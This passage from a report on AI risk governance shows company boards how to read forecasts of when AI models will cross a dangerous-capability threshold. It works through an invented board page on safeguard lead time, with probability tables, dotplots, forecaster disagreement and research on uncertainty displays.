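The sample was small, and the lead researcher already knew 11 of the 24 interviewees. Interviewees may also play down how much they shape the reports, so the interviews show how shaping happens but not how often. The reports were financial, so directors could eventually compare them with audited accounts. Managers have more freedom with a forecast of a dangerous capability, because they can choose the period, the test and the central estimate. On a risk matrix, they can also call a chance 24% instead of 26%. Talbot accepts that people with an agenda can produce misleading ratings from a risk matrix.

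### Training, committees and advisers

A director who will see the same chart every quarter could learn to read it in one session. An hour's training seemed to help the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, and the people in the flood experiments got used to unfamiliar labels within minutes. The most useful exercise would probably be to show directors an old board page with the outcome hidden, ask them how likely a safeguard is to be late, and then tell them what happened. But the experiments with logarithmic charts showed that training has limits.

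A small committee can spend an hour with the forecasters before the full board considers the forecast for a few minutes. The EU Code already calls for signatories to give a committee or an independent council oversight of these risks. The blog post recommends dividing AI work among existing committees, so a risk committee might examine the forecast while the audit committee checks past forecasts against outcomes. Other directors may defer to the committee, but it can reduce that risk by reporting its disagreements along with its conclusion.

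An independent adviser is more useful against filtering, provided they report to the board and see the forecast before managers edit it. METR could see what Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" left out only because it had also read the private report. An adviser who received only the finished board paper could not notice such an omission.

One executive in the interviews had a simpler way to catch unclear writing. She presented each financial report to her chief executive, who had no financial background and told her at once if something made no sense. Forecasters could do the same with a colleague from another department. The colleague would read the page and then say, without looking at it, when the safeguard has to be ready and how likely it is to be late.

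## A worked board page on lead time

On 1 January 2027 an imaginary company asks its board to pay for new security safeguards, and its forecasters have to tell directors whether the safeguards will be ready in time. All the company's numbers are invented:

- Its best model has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, with a 95% interval of 4 to 16 hours.
- The company has set its capability threshold at a time horizon of 64 hours.
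- The forecasters expect time horizons to double every 4 months, with an 80% interval of 3 to 5.3 months.
- The safeguards take 10 months to build.

The best real models passed 8 hours during 2026, but small numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

### From doublings to months

Going from 8 hours to 64 takes three doublings (16, 32, 64). The lead time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so its median is 3 × 4 = 12 months.

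Both inputs are uncertain. Four doublings remain if the model's true time horizon is 4 hours, but only two if it is 16 hours. The forecasters combine this uncertainty with the uncertainty about the doubling time by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and a spread of 0.28 means errors of roughly 28% are typical. The middle 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, and the middle 80% within 1.28.

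| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings remaining | log₂(64 ÷ 8) | 3, with a 95% interval of 2 to 4 |
| Spread of the number of doublings | (1 ÷ 1.96) ÷ 3 | 0.17 |
| Spread of the doubling time | ln(4 ÷ 3) ÷ 1.28 | 0.22 |
| Spread of the lead time | √(0.17² + 0.22²) | 0.28 |
| 80% interval for the lead time | 12 × e^(±1.28 × 0.28) | about 8 to 17 months |
| Distance from 10 months to the median | ln(10 ÷ 12) ÷ 0.28 | 0.65 standard deviations below |
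| Chance of a lead time under 10 months | area of the bell curve below that point | about 26% |

On the central estimates, the safeguards would be ready on 1 November 2027, two months before the median crossing date of 1 January 2028. But there is about a 26% chance that a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. When that happens, the gap lasts about six weeks on average. To bring the chance down to 10%, the company would have to finish the safeguards in a little over eight months.

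The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the number of doublings follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true. Without that assumption the answer is 27%, so the last digit is not very reliable.

It also depends on the two uncertainties being independent, meaning that an error in one input gives no clue to an error in the other, but they may be correlated. If the tests overstate how long the hardest tasks take people, today's time horizon is below 8 hours and recent growth was slower than it looked. Both would lengthen the lead time. The chance of being late rises to about 30% if the correlation between the number of doublings and the doubling time is 0.5, and falls to about 18% if it is −0.5.

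### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption | Chance of being late |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 26% |
| Safeguards take 7.5 to 13.3 months (80% interval) | 31% |
| 15% weight on a faster trend, with a doubling time of 2.5 months | 35% |
| Both of these changes | 38% |
| Work starts three months later | 61% |

Uncertainty about the safeguards raises the risk even though their median stays at ten months, because with two months of slack an overrun does more harm than an early finish does good. The engineers' 80% range may also be too narrow. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that software developers estimating how long their work would take gave equally wide ranges whether asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence. If the engineers' range contains only half the outcomes, the chance of being late is 36%, not 31%.

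Under the faster trend, the median lead time is 7.5 months and the chance of being late is about 85%, assuming the same spread. The overall chance of being late is 0.85 × 26% + 0.15 × 85%, or about 35%. A doubling time of 2.5 months is 1.6 times as fast as one of 4 months, well within the range of speed-ups that METR thought possible at Anthropic. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. Experts have missed such a change before. Mowshowitz points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

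A possible slowdown would only partly offset this. Suppose the forecasters also see a 15% chance of a return to METR's original seven-month doubling time. The chance of being late then falls from 35% to 31%, because a slowdown, if it happens, can at most remove the 26% risk, while a speed-up would add almost 60 percentage points to it.

The result depends heavily on judgement. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. With those figures, the imaginary company would have only a 9% chance of being late. But that interval assumes steady growth and treats the human task times as known, and by the paper's own account its intervals are too narrow. METR's more recent figure of 3.6 months, combined with the invented spread, gives a 39% chance.

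### The same result in six formats

| Format | What the director sees | What the director may believe |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | "We expect a crossing on 1 January 2028." | The safeguards will be ready two months early. |
| Interval | "The lead time is 8 to 17 months (80% interval)." | Ten months is a little tight, but how tight is unclear. |
| Word with a number | "26% (unlikely) that the safeguards will be late" | The plan will probably work, with a risk that can be weighed against its cost. |
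| Frequency | "In 26 of 100 cases like this, the safeguards would be late." | Being late is a real possibility. |
| Fan chart | A line that reaches 64 hours in January 2028, inside a band that reaches it between September 2027 and June 2028 | Models will still be below the threshold in November. |
| Pair of scenarios | "If time horizons double every 4 months, we are two months early. If they double every 3 months, we are one month late." | The two outcomes are about equally likely. |

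The interval contains most of what a director needs, but the director still has to choose a date to plan for. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) reports that people who interpreted the IPCC's terms usually gave a best estimate close to the middle of their own range. A director who does the same with 8 to 17 months will plan for about 12.5 months. That is close to the true median, but it again suggests that there is time to spare when compared with ten months.

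The fan chart can mislead in the same way. On 1 November its 80% band runs from roughly 24 to 96 hours, but its central line, at about 45 hours, looks safely below the 64-hour threshold. A director has to notice how much of the band is above the threshold and then estimate the probability from the shading. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) warns that viewers may not easily understand this extra layer of information.

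The scenarios leave out the uncertainty about today's time horizon, which accounts for more than a third of the variance in the logarithm of the lead time. They also need probabilities, since the forecasters give only a 10% chance to a doubling time of 3 months or less.

A quantile dotplot is another way to show a frequency. Each dot stands for an equal share of the probability. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested these plots on a decision much like the board's. They gave 408 people an imitation bus app and asked them to choose when to arrive at the stop. Participants earned money for staying longer at home or at an event, lost money while waiting at the stop, and reached their destination late if they missed the bus. Each person used the same display for up to 40 choices and learned the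 outcome of each one.

By the last round, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time. A curve showing the chance that the bus had not yet come did nearly as well. Sentences that gave a probability were less reliable, since those with a 60% or 99% chance helped but those with an 85% chance were hardly better than the single time. This is another reason to print the one probability that the decision needs.

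Much of the dotplot's advantage appeared only with practice, though, and a board may make this decision only once. Readers also need to know what the dots mean. In a pilot study for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people unfamiliar with dotplots found them fuzzier than a smooth curve. In a second pilot that included an explanation, participants found the dotplots more concrete.

### Board page: security safeguards, 1 January 2027 (invented)

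> We ask the board to approve $30 million today for safeguards that take ten months to build, and to decide whether a lower chance of being late is worth another $6 million. "Late" means that one of our models crosses the 64-hour threshold before the safeguards are working. We would then have to postpone a release, which would cost about $40 million.

| Option | Safeguards ready | Chance of being late |
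|---|---|---|
| Start today | 1 November 2027 | about 25 in 100 |
| Start today with more staff (another $6 million) | 1 September 2027 | under 10 in 100 |
| Wait for the April meeting | 1 February 2028 | about 60 in 100 |

> The early date is mid-September 2027. There is a 10 in 100 chance that a model crosses the threshold before then. The even-odds date is January 2028. A crossing is as likely before this date as after it. Each dot is a 5 in 100 chance that a model first crosses the threshold in that dot's two-month period. If we start today, we are late in the cases shown by the five dots before November.

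| Period | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| July–August 2027 | ● |
| September–October 2027 | ● ● ● ● |
| November–December 2027 | ● ● ● ● ● |
| January–February 2028 | ● ● ● ● |
| March–April 2028 | ● ● ● |
| May–June 2028 | ● ● |
| July 2028 or later | ● |

> Confidence: Low. Few of our test tasks take a person longer than 16 hours, and nobody outside the company has checked this forecast. The chances above already allow for errors in the tests, so they need no further adjustment for that.
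>
> Forecasters: Three of our five forecasters put the chance of being late, if we start today, at 10 in 100. The other two put it at 50 in 100. The two groups disagree about how capable today's best model is.
>
> What would change the estimate: We will finish a set of longer tests in March. If they show a time horizon of about 11 hours, the chance of being late would rise to 50 in 100. If they show about 6 hours, it would fall to 10 in 100. The table assumes that the work keeps to schedule and that progress continues at its recent pace. Allowing for delays and a 15 in 100 chance of faster progress would raise the chance of being late from 25 in 100 to about 40 in 100.
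>
> Past forecasts: In January 2026 we made these forecasts of our best model's time horizon.

| Date | Central estimate | 80% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 1.7 hours | 1.1 to 2.8 hours | 2 hours |
| September 2026 | 3 hours | 1.7 to 5.3 hours | 4 hours |
| January 2027 | 5.3 hours | 2.7 to 10 hours | 8 hours |

> All three forecasts were too low because we expected a doubling time of five months. We now use four months. With the old figure, the chance of being late would have been under 10 in 100.

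### Which choices have evidence behind them

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| A number for every chance | Experiments with members of the public who read climate and intelligence reports |
| The chance at the date when the safeguards are ready | Road-salting and bus experiments, in which people made many small decisions |
| Dots with an explanation | The bus experiment and the dotplot pilots |
| A confidence level with reasons | Experiments with online participants |
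| An early date and an even-odds date | Hurricane forecasters' interviews, focus groups and surveys, but no experiment on decisions |
| Chances rounded to the nearest 5 in 100 | Accuracy in a forecasting tournament, not readers' understanding |
| The effect of waiting until April | Untested |
| Past forecasts beside outcomes | Untested |
| Separate estimates from the forecasters | Untested on a board page |

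None of the experiments involved a company board choosing a safeguard. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists for decisions as under-researched. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* does cite studies in which non-experts could use uncertainty information when its format suited the decision. Those studies are the main reason to put the options table first. Each row gives the chance of a crossing by one possible completion date, so directors don't have to work it out from a chart.

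The evidence for stating confidence comes from *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports two experiments with 90 people each. Participants saw dotplots of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them before a freezing night cost $6,000, so sending them paid off whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. In the first experiment, people took slightly too much risk when they saw only the dots. They became more cautious as the forecasters' stated confidence fell, and were too cautious when it was low.

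This is a reason for a company to include the confidence level, but also to tell directors what the probabilities already cover. Roughly half the participants in the first experiment hardly changed their decisions even when confidence was low, so the stated confidence level will probably influence some directors much more than others.

The page also gives the $40 million cost and the price of extra staff, so that directors can weigh them against the 25 in 100 chance. The 25 is open to question. The imaginary team treats delays and faster progress as tests of the forecast because nobody could defend a particular weight for them. If the forecasters believed in the 15% weight and the range of completion dates, they should put 40 in the table and describe 25 as the chance if everything goes to plan.

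### Does one percentage hide a disagreement?

A single figure can hide disagreement among the forecasters. Three at 10% and two at 50% average 26%, but the average would be the same if all five had said 26%. Real summaries have this problem too. Brinsa reports that *most* of the METR staff who worked on the Anthropic assessment thought progress had roughly doubled in speed, which leaves open what the others thought.

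In the invented case, the three calmer forecasters think the best model's true time horizon is about 6 hours, and the other two think it is about 11. All five expect the same doubling time. A director who knows this can see what the March test would settle, which the average alone doesn't show.

Despite the disagreement, the board has little reason to wait for the test, because starting now lowers the chance of being late whichever forecasters are right. Postponing the decision from January to April would raise that chance from 10% to about 45% if the calmer forecasters are right, and from 50% to almost 90% if the other two are. The board could also ask for the test sooner. METR says evaluating a model on its tasks typically takes at least one to two weeks, so a company that already had enough long tasks could run the test before the meeting.

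Whether to spend the extra $6 million on staff is a harder choice. By the three calmer forecasters' estimates, more staff would cut the chance of being late from 10% to about 1%, an expected saving of $3.6 million on the $40 million cost of being late. By the other two's estimates, it would cut the chance from 50% to about 16%, saving $13.6 million. The average saving of $7.6 million exceeds the cost of the staff, so a board that trusts all five equally should pay for them, although three of the five would advise against it. Directors who saw only the average 26% chance of being late would not know that they were going against most of the forecasters.

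Printing the separate estimates also has a drawback. Smithson reports that people generally prefer vague forecasts that agree to precise ones that conflict, so directors may trust the forecast less when they see 10 and 50 side by side. A forecaster could avoid this by writing "10 to 50 in 100", but directors would probably read that as an interval centred on 30, which none of the five forecasters believes.
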